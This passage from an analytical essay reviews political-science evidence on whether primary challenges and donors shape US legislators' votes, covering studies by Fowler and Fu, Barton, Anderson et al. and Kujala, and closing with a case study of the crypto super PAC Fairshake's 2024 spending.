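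Filing deadlines offer another test for standing fear. If members vote to keep rivals out of the race, those who reach the deadline unopposed should then vote less extremely and less often with their party. In the House, Fowler and Fu found the reverse. After the deadline, unopposed members became 0.26 points more likely to cast an extreme vote and 0.21 points more likely to vote with their party. Both changes are statistically significant but very small. They might reflect members who had been voting more moderately to discourage a moderate challenger, or they might be noise. Unopposed senators became less extreme by 0.63 points, but that result isn't statistically significant. These results offer little evidence that members vote to deter challengers, although a member who gets past one deadline still has to worry about the next.

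In the House, the effect of primary dates was largest between about 2010 and 2014. It did not grow after Eric Cantor lost to an almost unknown challenger in 2014, though his defeat might have been expected to scare other members. If it did make them more afraid all year round, Fowler and Fu wouldn't be able to detect that.

Kamarck and Wallner (2018), in *Anticipating Trouble*, think the fear is mostly of this permanent kind. They quote Boatright's view that nobody can conclusively measure whether incumbents change their behaviour to ward off challengers, and rely on interviews and earlier research instead. They argue that members worry whether or not they have an opponent, and exaggerate how often challengers win. One defeat can therefore discipline several members. Stephen Moore, who founded the conservative Club for Growth, said of an attempt to unseat Senator Arlen Specter, "If we beat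 Specter, we won't have any trouble with wayward Republicans anymore."

Kamarck and Wallner also suggest that advances in campaign technology can make members feel threatened even by second-tier challengers. If they are right, AI could frighten incumbents before it helps any challenger win. However, their evidence shows what politicians worry about better than it shows how many legislative votes change as a result.

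### Measuring the threat instead of the challenge

Barton (2022), in *The primary threat*, tries to measure incumbents' ongoing fear of a primary by estimating the share of the vote that a challenger from the party's ideological extreme could expect to win against each incumbent, including those who had no such challenger. The estimate depends on how well these challengers did across the party that year and in similar districts.

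For example, Kurt Schrader, a moderate Democrat from Oregon, faced a fairly strong challenge from the left in 2020. Peter DeFazio, another moderate Democrat, represented a similar district nearby. Barton used the vote for Schrader's challenger to estimate how well a left-wing challenger might have done against DeFazio.

In *Congress is polarized. Fear of being 'primaried' is one reason* (2022), Barton describes an analysis of how often 1,360 legislators co-sponsored bills with members of the other party from 1980 to 2016. Co-sponsoring means publicly signing on to someone else's bill, which members can do or refuse to do without waiting for a vote. The growing threat of ideological primary challenges explained about a quarter of the fall in bipartisan co-sponsorship since the 1980s, with nearly equal effects in the two parties.

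Schrader's record fits the pattern. One index ranked him the tenth most bipartisan member of the House in 2013–14, and he first faced a challenge from the left in 2014. He ranked 50th in the next Congress, then 59th, then in the high 90s. He was still in the most bipartisan quarter of the House, and he lost the 2022 primary to a challenger from the left anyway.

Barton's figure of a quarter and Fowler and Fu's 1 percent measure different things. Barton's is a share of an increase over several decades, while theirs is a share of the whole gap between the parties. Barton's measure also includes ongoing fear of a primary, which theirs mostly leaves out. A member who stops signing on to the other party's bills may still vote exactly as before, and Barton accepts that earlier research found little effect on roll-call votes.

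Barton's estimate is less reliable as causal evidence than the comparison around primary dates, which largely removes the effect of slow changes. Ideological challengers became stronger over the same decades in which voters sorted themselves into more uniform parties and party leaders became more combative. Those changes could have produced both stronger challengers and less co-operation. Two similar districts are also likely to change in similar ways, so DeFazio might have moved left because his voters did, not because of what happened to Schrader. But the comparison around primary dates answers a narrower question, and the true effect of constant fear probably lies between the two estimates.

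### Turning down half a loaf

Researchers can also ask legislators what they are afraid of. In *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong study what they call half-loaf compromises, proposals that would bring policy closer to what a legislator wants, but not all the way. For instance, a legislator who wants a tobacco tax of $2 a pack might vote against raising it from $1 to $1.50.

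The Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?* describes a survey that asked 257 state legislators about a hypothetical change in their state's gas tax, which would move it halfway to the level each legislator preferred. The survey used a hypothetical vote because it is hard to know a legislator's ideal policy in real ones. Although the change was an improvement by the legislators' own standards, 23 percent said they would vote against it. Across the book's surveys of state legislators and city officials, the share ranged from 13 to 23 percent.

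That is enough to defeat popular bills. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a 100-member legislature in which 60 members would benefit from a compromise. If a fifth of those 60 reject it for not going far enough, the compromise gets 48 votes and fails.

Fear of voters seems to be part of the reason legislators reject compromises. The chapter *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* (2020) reports that state legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish them for compromising were 21 percent less likely to vote for the proposal. *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* (2020) describes in-person surveys that asked whether legislators were most afraid of general-election voters, primary voters or donors. Most respondents named primary voters.

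The fear is exaggerated but not baseless. In survey experiments by Anderson and colleagues, most primary voters rewarded a legislator for compromising, but about a third opposed the particular deal and would punish a vote for it. A legislator could gain votes overall and still worry about that third, who may be more active and more likely to remember the vote.

These results show a much larger effect than the roll-call studies do, but they come from hypothetical votes. The 21 percent figure is also a correlation. A legislator who hates compromise may assume that voters hate it too, so the fear could be a result of the legislator's views rather than a cause of the vote. One of the book's experiments gives stronger evidence of cause because it randomly assigned legislators to imagine negotiating in private or in a public meeting. Those who imagined negotiating in private said they were more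 likely to compromise. That suggests legislators worry about who is watching, though it doesn't show that they were thinking of primary voters.

### When primary voters want something different

Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong studied real Senate votes in *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates* (2023). They used a survey of 64,600 Americans to estimate what each senator's primary voters and general-election voters thought about 21 issues. In 72 percent of the combinations of a senator and an issue, majorities of both groups took the same side. The other cases are the interesting ones because the senator has to disappoint one of the groups.

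A senator in that position often has more to lose in the primary, because primary voters are mostly from one party and tend to agree with each other. Suppose 70 percent of a senator's primary voters support a bill and 30 percent oppose it, while the general electorate opposes it by 55 to 45. Anderson and colleagues multiply the gap between supporters and opponents by the "effect of alignment", which measures how much an incumbent's winning margin changes when voters agree with the incumbent instead of disagreeing. If this effect is 0.25 in both elections, voting yes instead of no improves the senator's primary margin by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points but worsens the general-election margin by only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points.

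Agreeing with voters on the issues may also matter more in primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. In an experiment with more than 13,000 people, a hypothetical senator either agreed with the respondent on three issues or disagreed on all three. Agreement raised the senator's margin by 89 points in a primary and 53 points in a general election. Anderson and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller in real elections, where voters know less about voting records and more about everything else. But even if the effect were the same in both elections, senators would have more to gain by siding with their primary voters in 73 percent of the cases where primary and general election voters disagreed. With the effects measured in the experiment, the share rises to 84 percent.

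They then matched the survey to eight Senate roll calls on subjects such as gun control, immigration and abortion. In 235 cases, a senator's primary voters and general-election voters were on opposite sides, and senators voted with the primary majority in 66 percent of them. In these cases, when support among primary voters was 10 points higher, the senator was 4 points more likely to vote yes. Support in the general electorate made no detectable difference.

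This fits the idea that senators fear their primaries, but it would also happen if they didn't. A Republican senator who opposes gun control out of conviction will usually agree with Republican primary voters, and may have won the nomination for that reason. Unlike the work on primary dates, the study doesn't compare how the same senator votes when the danger is higher and when it is lower. In the remaining third of cases, senators went against their primary voters, apparently willing to take the risk.

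### Loyalty or extremity?

Most of this evidence is about how extreme legislators are and has little bearing on whether they obey a leader. The clearest evidence on loyalty comes from *Getting "Primaried" in the Senate* (Meyer, 2022), which found that senators with a primary challenger voted with their party's leadership more often, especially when the challenger was strong. This is close to the effect a party leader would want from a primary threat.

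Other studies give it only weak support. Fowler and Fu note that none of the earlier work on roll calls, including Meyer's, accounts for differences between the bills that come up before and after a primary. Among senators with challengers, they found that party-line voting fell by 0.26 points after the primary, well within the range of chance. Among House members with challengers, it fell by a statistically significant 0.31 points, so these members may be slightly more loyal before the primary. *Assessing U.S. Senators' Response to a Competitive Primary Challenge*, a master's thesis, compared senators after the election. Those who had survived a competitive primary voted with their party somewhat more often than other senators, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

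A primary challenge can also make members less loyal. In a 2019 study that Fowler and Fu summarise, Caitlin Jewitt and Sarah Treul looked at incumbents who beat a challenger from their party's extreme in primaries from 2000 to 2012. In the following Congress, those in the majority party voted with their party less often, especially on important votes. Those in the minority party didn't change their voting in general but became more loyal on important votes.

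The difference makes sense because the majority has to pass bills, which usually means compromise. A majority member who wants to look like a purist can vote no and complain that the bill is too weak. A minority member who votes against the same bill can take an extreme position and stay loyal to the party. A threat from the party's flank can therefore lead members to vote against their leaders when the party is in power and needs their votes.

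In 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, some of their most conservative members opposed a bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act because it didn't repeal the whole law. Anderson and colleagues use the episode as an example of legislators rejecting a compromise that would have given them part of what they wanted. They don't show that fear of a primary decided those votes, but the members who refused were both extreme and disloyal to their party.

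Barton's results are harder to interpret, because a member who stops co-sponsoring bills with the other party may be pleasing the leadership, the activists or both. Fowler and Fu, however, conclude that primaries increase extremism more than party unity.

This doesn't rule out a strong effect on loyalty when a party leader sponsors the challenger. WashU, Butler's university, links Donald Trump's support for challengers to pressure on Republicans to back the president's agenda, even where it is unpopular with general-election voters. The studies above sort challengers by money, quality or ideology, but not by who backed them. If a president's threats make some members more loyal while an activist group's threats make others less loyal, these effects would partly cancel out in the averages.

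## Do primaries make legislatures more polarized?

Primaries can also polarize a legislature by replacing its members, even if no member changes how they vote. In 2020 Scott Tipton, a five-term House Republican from Colorado, lost a primary to Lauren Boebert, who argued that he wasn't conservative enough. Tipton had Trump's endorsement, but his voting record was more liberal than those of 62 percent of House Republicans. Only 19 percent of the district's eligible voters took part in the primary. Boebert won the seat in November.

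Unite America's *Partisan Primaries Distort Representation and Fuel Dysfunction* uses this defeat as a case study. Unite America campaigns for primary reform, and its case rests on a popular argument with four steps:

1. Few people vote in primaries.
2. Those who do have more extreme views than other voters.
3. They therefore nominate more extreme candidates.
4. In safe seats, those nominees go on to win in November.

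Few people vote in primaries, and turnout has lagged well behind that of general elections for decades (Podkul and Zeppos, 2017). But low turnout doesn't seem to produce more extreme members. In *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010) compared senators first elected in years of high and low primary turnout between 1948 and 2006. An increase in turnout of two standard deviations, which is large, was associated with senators being less than 0.08 standard deviations closer to the centre. When they compared each state party only with itself, higher turnout was associated with more extreme senators. Neither result was statistically significant.

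### How unusual are primary voters?

A party's primary voters are bound to be more extreme than the November electorate, which includes the other party's supporters. It is less obvious that they are more extreme than the party's own November voters.

In *Institution of Nomination and the Policy Ideology of Primary Electorates*, Hill (2015) found that the primary electorate was less centrist than the general electorate in every House district, and less centrist than the party's own November voters in almost every district. Hill matched two surveys of about 55,000 Americans each, from 2010 and 2012, to official records of who had voted, and scored people's conservatism from their answers to 17 policy questions. Hill then smoothed the district estimates to compensate for small samples.

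The gap between primary voters and the party's November voters is fairly small. If a Democratic member's November voters are 0.7 standard deviations to the left of the average person surveyed, Hill's regression predicts that the member's primary voters in a state without closed primaries are about 0.94 to the left, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation further. For a Republican whose November voters are equally far to the right, the figure is 1.0. Some of this gap may arise because Hill's primary group includes only voters who said they were registered with the party, while the November group includes independents who voted for its candidate.

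*On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates* (Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite, that primary voters had similar policy views to the party's other voters. It also used turnout records, along with five surveys from 2008 to 2014. *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization*, by Burden and Kim, describes the disagreement between Hill and Sides as unresolved. In Unite America's survey of Boebert's district, 60 percent of Republican primary voters called themselves very conservative, against 35 percent of Republicans who voted only in November. But Unite America chose that district after an insurgent had won there, so it is a poor guide to other districts.

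Burden and Kim suggest that primary voters may contribute to polarization even if their views are ordinary, because they care more about the issues. Using surveys from 1988 to 2020, they compared people with the same party identification who differed on one issue but agreed on three others. Among primary voters, those with the most liberal view on abortion had about eight times the odds of voting for the Democratic presidential candidate as those with the most conservative view. Among people who voted only in the general election, they had about four times the odds. Government spending also mattered more to primary voters, but the differences on health insurance and aid to Black Americans weren't statistically significant. These were general-election votes, so they are only indirect evidence of how people choose between candidates of the same party.

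Primary electorates may also have become more extreme over time. Seth Hill and Chris Tausanovitch, whom Unite America quotes, describe a feedback loop in which extreme primary voters help elect extreme legislators, who then cause voters to sort in a way that makes the primary electorate narrower and even more extreme. This is compatible with the findings of Sides and colleagues, who include Tausanovitch, because primary voters can become more extreme and still resemble the rest of their party if moderates leave it altogether. In that case, higher turnout among the remaining members would do little to moderate the nominees.

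### Do they choose more extreme nominees?

Primary voters don't consistently choose the more extreme candidate. According to Burden and Kim's review of earlier research, the winners and losers of congressional primaries usually don't differ systematically in how extreme they are. Hirano and colleagues compared senators of the same party from the same state and found no significant relation between an extreme voting record and success in the primary. They acknowledge that Brady, Han and Pope had earlier found that House members with more extreme records got a larger share of the primary vote.

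Primary defeats alone can't have changed Congress much. Unite America counts nine House members who lost primaries in 2018 and 2020 to challengers from their party's ideological flank. Even if all nine challengers had won in November, they would hold only about 2 percent of House seats. Any large effect of primaries on who gets elected must therefore come mainly from open seats, where no incumbent is running.

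Extreme candidates also tend to do worse in general elections. Hirano and colleagues found that senators with more extreme voting records did worse, although their data end in 2006. In a competitive state or district, primary voters who want their party to win have a reason to choose someone more moderate than they would like. Some probably do, but Hill cites evidence from California that primary voters are much more likely to vote for the candidate they prefer than to vote strategically. In a safe seat, they have little reason to compromise, because an extreme nominee can lose some votes and still win.

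### What happened when states changed the rules?

Hirano and colleagues found that members of Congress did not become more extreme relative to their party after their states switched from conventions to primaries. They studied seven states that began requiring primaries for congressional nominations unusually late, from Utah in 1938 to Indiana in 1976. They measured how much more extreme each member was than the party's average, using DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from −1 to 1. After the change, House members became 0.078 less extreme on this measure. Senators became 0.043 less extreme, which could easily be chance.

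That evidence against the popular argument is not very strong. As Hill points out, this kind of comparison assumes that the people who chose nominees before primaries had different preferences from primary voters. If convention delegates were just as extreme, replacing them with primary voters would change little. The reforms also took place decades ago, when the parties were closer together.

More recent reforms that opened primaries to voters outside the party seem to have little effect on who takes part. In 2010, the standard deviation of primary voters' views was 1.08 in states with closed or semi-closed primaries and 1.07 elsewhere. California replaced its semi-closed primary with a top-two system in 2012, and Hill found that the spread of views among its primary voters, relative to the spread in closed-primary states, was the same as in 2010.

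The legislators don't change much either. In *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?*, McGhee, Masket and colleagues studied nearly 18,000 state legislators elected from 1992 to 2010, when state parties changed their primary rules 22 times. All the legislators were newly elected, so the results measure the rules' effect on who gets elected. The study mainly compared states that changed their rules with states that didn't.

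Democrats elected in fully open primaries were 0.22 points more moderate than those elected in closed ones, while the effect on Republicans was close to zero. The two parties were 0.96 points apart in the median state. Democrats elected in semi-closed primaries, which admit independents, were 0.12 points more liberal than those elected in closed ones, and Republicans were 0.10 points more conservative, the opposite of the intended effect. None of these results held up in every version of the analysis.

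McGhee and colleagues also studied what happened after a 2000 Supreme Court decision ended the "blanket" primary in Alaska, California and Washington. Blanket primaries let voters choose a candidate from any party for each office. The states had to adopt more restrictive rules, which should have made legislators more extreme if open primaries moderate them, but only California's Democrats clearly became more extreme.

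### Top-two primaries

The case that a top-two system helps moderates is stronger, because two candidates of the same party can face each other in November. McGhee and Shor's *Has the Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates?* describes a 2012 race in a heavily Democratic district of the California Assembly. Michael Allen, from the party's liberal union wing, led the primary with 31 percent of the vote. Marc Levine, a more moderate Democrat whom party leaders had discouraged from running, came second with 24 percent, just ahead of a Republican with 21. Under the old rules, Allen would have faced the Republican and probably won easily. Instead he faced Levine, who could appeal to voters outside the party and won 51 percent to 49.

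Researchers disagree about whether this happens often enough to change a legislature. Grose (2020), in *Reducing Legislative Polarization*, scored US House members from 2003 to 2018 on a scale from 0 (most moderate) to 1 (most extreme). Members from states with top-two primaries were about 0.07 points less extreme than those from states with closed or semi-closed primaries, and about 0.10 points less extreme than those from states with closed primaries alone. Among newly elected members, the gap between top-two and closed primaries was about 0.18 points, which is large on this scale.

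McGhee and Shor found much less in California and Washington. Among state legislators, only California's Democrats became clearly more moderate relative to their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.14 points after accounting for how partisan their districts were. Even that result falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for testing several groups, and California had relaxed its term limits at the same time. In the US House, where those limits don't apply, California's Democrats moved only 0.03 points toward the centre, and the other three groups of members from the two states didn't move at all.

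This is hard to reconcile with Grose's results. Grose's data cover more years and include Louisiana, where a court decision forced the state to suspend its version of the system for two elections. But Grose's top-two estimate relies on changes in only three states, so it could reflect something unusual about one of them. There is reasonable evidence that the system moderated California's Democrats, but not that it would do the same elsewhere.

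### Who decides to run?

Voters can nominate a moderate only if one runs. McGhee and Shor argue that the success of open primaries depends more on whether moderates run than on how many people vote across party lines. If moderates think open primaries improve their chances, more of them will run and some will win.

Many moderates currently don't run for Congress. In a 2014 study that Unite America summarises, Danielle Thomsen looked at 569 state legislators who might have run and found that their ideological fit with their party in Congress influenced whether they did. As Congress becomes more polarized, fewer moderates feel they belong there, and the pool of candidates becomes more extreme before anyone votes. Cheap primary threats could make this worse by making the job less attractive.

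Primaries may still improve the choice of candidates in other ways. Hirano and Snyder (2014) found that open-seat primaries in the party that dominates a district attract more high-quality politicians than other primaries, and that voters tend to choose them. High-quality candidates aren't necessarily moderate, though. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government still lists it as an open question whether top-two systems attract more moderates.

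### What would more challengers do?

Cheaper campaigns would affect who runs more directly than who votes. Suppose that 60 percent of voters in an open-seat primary prefer a moderate and 40 percent prefer an extremist. With one candidate of each kind, the moderate wins. If a second moderate enters and the two split their supporters evenly, each gets 30 percent and the extremist wins with 40. In a state with runoffs, such as Texas, the extremist would then face one of the moderates and probably lose. If the second entrant is an extremist instead, the original moderate wins by a larger margin. McGhee and colleagues cite formal models in which extremists win crowded races even though the median primary voter is moderate.

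Extra challengers can also save an incumbent. An incumbent with 45 percent support would lose to a single challenger but beat two who split the other 55 percent evenly. A sponsor who wants to remove a member therefore needs to unite the opposition behind one candidate, which gets harder if anyone can afford to run.

Alaska's experience suggests that more extremists can run without more of them winning. In 2022 the state first used a top-four primary followed by a general election in which voters ranked the candidates. Wright, Reilly and Lublin (2025), in *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform*, found that more extremists ran for the state legislature than before, but that the winners were more likely to be centrists. This was a single election, and Alaska had changed both rounds of voting at once. In an ordinary party primary, by contrast, a more extreme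 candidate who beats a moderate keeps the moderate off the November ballot.

Challengers may influence incumbents even when they lose. They can shift incumbents' campaign positions, as described earlier, and Case argues that campaign promises often carry over into what members do in office. A wave of new challengers could therefore push members toward the extremes or toward the centre, depending on who runs. Unite America expects extreme challengers to have the advantage, because the voters, donors and interest groups that are easiest to mobilise tend to prefer them. Cheap campaigning would strengthen that advantage if these groups used it to back more candidates, but could weaken the advantage if moderates no longer needed the groups' money.

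## How much influence do primaries give donors?

Money may matter more in a primary than in a general election because voters have less to guide them. In November, most people can choose by party without knowing anything else about the candidates. Primary candidates usually belong to the same party, and challengers often start out unknown, so voters may first learn about them from advertising.

Low turnout also makes each vote won with donors' money a larger share of the total. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a House primary and 350,000 vote in the general election. Advertising that persuades 3,000 voters would add 5 percentage points to a candidate's share in the primary, but less than 1 point in the general election.

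But primary voters may be harder to sway than other voters. Burden and Kim cite evidence that they are more interested in politics and know more about it. An advertisement attacking an incumbent they have followed for years may not change many minds. Money probably helps more in a race for an open seat, where voters know little about any of the candidates.

### Nominees who resemble their donors

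Kujala (2019), in *Donors, Primary Elections, and Polarization in the United States*, argues that donors can demand policy positions in return for the money candidates need to win a primary. The study covers 3,600 people who won House primaries from 2002 to 2010. It compares each nominee's ideology with that of the district's voters, the party's supporters there, and local donors to the party's presidential candidates.

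Kujala (2022), in *Republican candidates listen to extremist donors more than voters*, reports results on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. When two districts' voters had the same views but one district's donors were a point more extreme, that district's incumbent was on average 1.12 points more extreme. For nominees in open seats, the difference was 1.56 points.

Among Republicans, only the donors' views were related to the nominee's, while among Democrats the views of the party's ordinary supporters were too. A one-point difference in those supporters' views was associated with a 0.68-point difference between incumbents. Democratic incumbents resembled their donors less in competitive districts than in safe ones, but Republicans resembled theirs equally in both.

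These figures probably exaggerate how much more donors matter than voters. Kujala scored candidates by who gave to them, and donors by whom they gave to, so a nominee who raised money locally would resemble local donors partly because of how the scores work. The estimates of voters' views are also less precise, because they come from about 100 survey respondents per party in each district, while the donors' averages come from more than 1,000 people. Such random error usually makes a group look less influential than it is.

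Even if the scores were perfect, donors could get like-minded nominees without changing anyone's mind, through the selection effect of funding candidates who already agree with them.

### What donors reward

Individual donors seem to care mostly about policy. Barber, Thrower and Canes-Wrone (*For Congressional donors, politicians' policy preferences are more important than their party*, 2016) surveyed more than 2,800 donors to the 2012 Senate elections and compared their views with senators' roll-call votes. A change of three votes in a donor's favour made that donor about 50 percent more likely to give to the senator, whether or not they belonged to the same party. The amount given depended much more on the donor's income than on the senator's record, so a senator who pleases donors gets more donors rather than larger donations.

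Donors were also about 50 percent more likely to give to a senator on a committee that dealt with their profession. Barber and colleagues found little sign that these donors expected special access or favours. The donors seemed to support senators who agreed with them about their industry. All this gives senators a reason to vote as donors wish, but it doesn't show that they do, because a senator who already agrees with many donors can collect the money without changing any votes.

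Access matters more to organised interests. Corporate PACs tend to give to incumbents of both parties (Canes-Wrone and Miller, *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House*). There is good evidence that donors get access. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and the researchers randomly varied whether it revealed that the attendees had donated. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to make themselves available when the organisation revealed this, according to *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024).

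Donors who want access have little reason to threaten a primary challenge, because it would antagonise the legislator they want to meet. Donors who want ideological purity are more likely to fund a challenger, but a moderate may have to change many votes to satisfy them. A donor who cares about one issue may need the legislator to change only one or two votes. If the legislator's voters hardly care about that issue, the legislator loses little by conforming, and even a modest threat may be enough.

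### Donors from outside the district

Many people who donate to House candidates can't vote for them. The median House incumbent raised 42 percent of individual donations from outside the district in 1990 and 72 percent in 2010. To find out whether these donors affect how members vote, Canes-Wrone and Miller used national surveys from 2006 to 2016 that asked people about bills before Congress. For each bill, they estimated what a party's donors nationwide wanted and what the residents of each member's district wanted.

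In 31 percent of cases, most of the party's donors disagreed with most of the district. Members voted with the donors in 81 percent of those cases. In 600 of them, the donors also disagreed with the party's own supporters in the district, and members still voted with the donors 66 percent of the time.

After accounting for the member's party and other factors, a 10-point rise in support among donors made a member 8 points more likely to vote the donors' way. The same rise in support in the district made a member 4.5 points more likely to vote the district's way. Members who relied more on outside money responded more strongly to donors. The 10-point rise among donors made members 6 points more likely to vote the donors' way if they raised a tenth of their individual donations outside the district, and 9 points more likely if they raised nine-tenths outside it.

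Donors had even more influence in safe seats. The effect was again 6 points in an evenly balanced district, but it was 17 points in a district 20 points more favourable to the member's party than the country as a whole. Canes-Wrone and Miller also followed individual members through redistricting, and found that they paid more attention to donors when their seats became safer.

This is surprising, since members in safe seats should need less money. Their parties may expect them to raise it for others. In July 2020, House Democrats asked ordinary members for $275,000 each in dues and fundraising, and James Clyburn, the third-ranking House Democrat, for $3.8 million. Members who fall short are less likely to get good committee seats. As one Republican staffer said, "you can't ascend unless you've shown loyalty through fundraising." Members in safe seats may also worry more about the primary,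 where angry donors could fund an opponent.

The main difficulty is separating donors' influence from that of party leaders and voters. A party's donors often want what its leaders want, so members who vote with the donors may simply be following the leadership. The study adjusts for party, and its results hold when it allows for the views of the national party's supporters, but neither adjustment fully captures leaders' pressure over a particular bill. Donors' views also correlate closely, at above 0.9, with those of the party's supporters in a member's district. Some of what looks like fear of primary voters may therefore be attention to donors, or the reverse.

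Battaglini and colleagues offer better evidence of cause, because they study what happens when a donor dies. They followed House candidates supported by the 1,000 largest donors of each election cycle from 2008 to 2018. Of these donors, 278 died. After losing a top donor, a candidate was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to win later elections. Candidates in office also became more aligned with their party after the death. While a top donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. About three-quarters of them stopped after the donor died.

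Large donors seem to pull legislators away from the party line, at least on matters that affect their businesses. The effects were stronger for prominent donors and seemed to work through their wider fundraising and social networks. The size of a donor's own gifts didn't explain them. Cheaper advertising would therefore not replace a donor who can bring in dozens of others.

### Small online donors

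Small donors may not offer a way out of this dependence. Grossmann (2026), in *The rise of small donors is mostly making politics worse*, interviews the political scientists Ray La Raja and Zach Albert about their book on people who give a candidate less than $200. They found that small donors' political views are nearly identical to those of large donors, although small donors are slightly more like the general public in income, age and education than large donors are. Donors who give less than $25 are the most representative.

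Other research also gives little reason to expect small donors to have a moderating influence. PolicyEd's *Donor Opinions and What Drives Them to Give* (2023) reports Canes-Wrone's view that, among people who give for policy or ideological reasons, small donors are more extreme than large ones. In the House study, Canes-Wrone and Miller found no significant difference in how members responded to donors who gave $100 or less and those who gave at least $1,000.

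Small donors let some challengers run without the backing of party leaders and wealthy donors. La Raja says insurgents rely on small donors more than other candidates do, and that a rush of small donations can persuade activists that a primary candidate is viable. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who beat Joe Crowley in 2018, now raises enough from small donors to fund other candidates like her. Moderates with little national profile find it much harder to raise money this way.

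The online platforms that handle these donations, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans, are also a useful precedent for AI because they made raising money much cheaper. The donations have been concentrated among a few candidates. Since 2016, the top ten Senate candidates have received about 60 percent of small donations to Senate candidates. In the House, which has more than a thousand candidates, the top ten received 30 to 40 percent.

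Albert thinks small donors have made politics more national and more polarized, but that both trends began without them. La Raja stresses that it is hard to isolate the effect of donors because they overlap so much with other activists. A legislator who fears a wave of small donations to a rival may really fear the activists behind it, who would also volunteer and vote.

### How Fairshake worked in 2024

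Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, could promise to fund a challenger on a scale that would frighten an incumbent, which no individual small donor can do. Fairshake and two affiliates, Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections. Most of the money came from a few companies. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* lists $48.5 million from the crypto exchange Coinbase. The industry provided almost half of all corporate donations to PACs in that cycle, according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

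Fairshake's strategy was to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this strategy as the model for later AI industry super PACs. The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror* quotes a *New Yorker* article in which a person familiar with Fairshake said, "if you are anti we will tear you apart."

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a progressive House Democrat, before the March 2024 primary for an open Senate seat in California. The advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter supported strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). If Fairshake's aim was to influence other politicians, the subject of the advertisements didn't matter as long as those politicians knew who had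 paid for them.

Fairshake and its affiliates spent in 65 congressional races. The table shows some of the most prominent races and, for comparison, spending by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby. Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush were two of the four House members who lost primaries that year.

| Candidate and race | Fairshake network's spending | AIPAC's role | Result |
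|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter, California Senate primary | About $10 million against | Helped Adam Schiff, who won the seat | Lost |
| Jamaal Bowman, New York House primary | $2.08 million against | Its super PAC spent $9.87 million against | Lost |
| Cori Bush, Missouri House primary | $1.41 million against | Its super PAC spent $5.24 million against | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown, Ohio Senate general election | $40.13 million for the opponent | Did not spend against Brown | Lost |
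| Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, Arizona and Michigan Senate general elections | About $20 million for the two Democrats | Spent very little | Both won |

Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value. The House also passed the Clarity Act, which would settle how the government regulates other digital assets. That bill stalled in the Senate until the Banking Committee approved a version in May 2026, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

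### Did the threat change votes?

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) attributes the stablecoin law to Fairshake's spending. The law did follow the spending, but Fairshake may have been taking credit for defeats that would have happened anyway. Porter finished third with about 15 percent of the vote, roughly half the second-place candidate's share, so $10 million in attacks probably didn't decide the race. Fairshake began spending against Bowman and Bush less than two weeks before their primaries. AIPAC's super PAC had started about a month earlier in Bowman's race and eight weeks earlier in Bush's.

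Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's discussions told Mueller it followed AIPAC into races. One said Fairshake's executives wanted the headlines and knew a race "might be a sure thing." Fairshake denies this and says it chose candidates by their positions on crypto.

AIPAC or its employees spent money in 61 of Fairshake's 65 races, but much of that overlap could be chance. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, and 469 seats in Congress were up for election. If each endorsement was in a different race, Fairshake would have overlapped with AIPAC in about 50 races by choosing at random. The timing of the spending against Bowman and Bush is better evidence that Fairshake followed AIPAC.

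Opposing candidates who were already likely to lose could still have made Fairshake's threat work. Other legislators only had to believe that Fairshake would spend against them and that its money could hurt their chances. One crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was to build a "mystique" that would stop politicians from crossing the industry. But politicians could also see that others, including AIPAC, had spent money against Bowman and Bush. Ohio was probably the more frightening example, because Fairshake spent far more there and AIPAC didn't oppose Brown. But Trump won Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway.

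Congress was also moving toward the crypto industry's position before most of these defeats. In May 2024, the Senate voted 60–38 to overturn a crypto accounting rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (Fortune, 2024). The same month, 71 House Democrats voted for FIT21, a bill similar to the Clarity Act. Porter had already lost by then, so a threat could have influenced these votes, but Bowman, Bush and Brown had not yet been defeated. Fourteen months later, 78 House Democrats voted for the Clarity Act. The increase of seven votes is weak evidence that the later defeats terrified Democrats.

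However, the politics had also changed. In 2024, most House Democrats followed the Biden administration in opposing the industry's bills. By 2025, no president of their own party was asking them to vote no, so more should have voted yes even without Fairshake. But Trump's family had invested heavily in crypto, which gave Democrats a new reason to oppose it. Fairshake may have kept some of them from changing sides, but the vote totals can't show whether it did.

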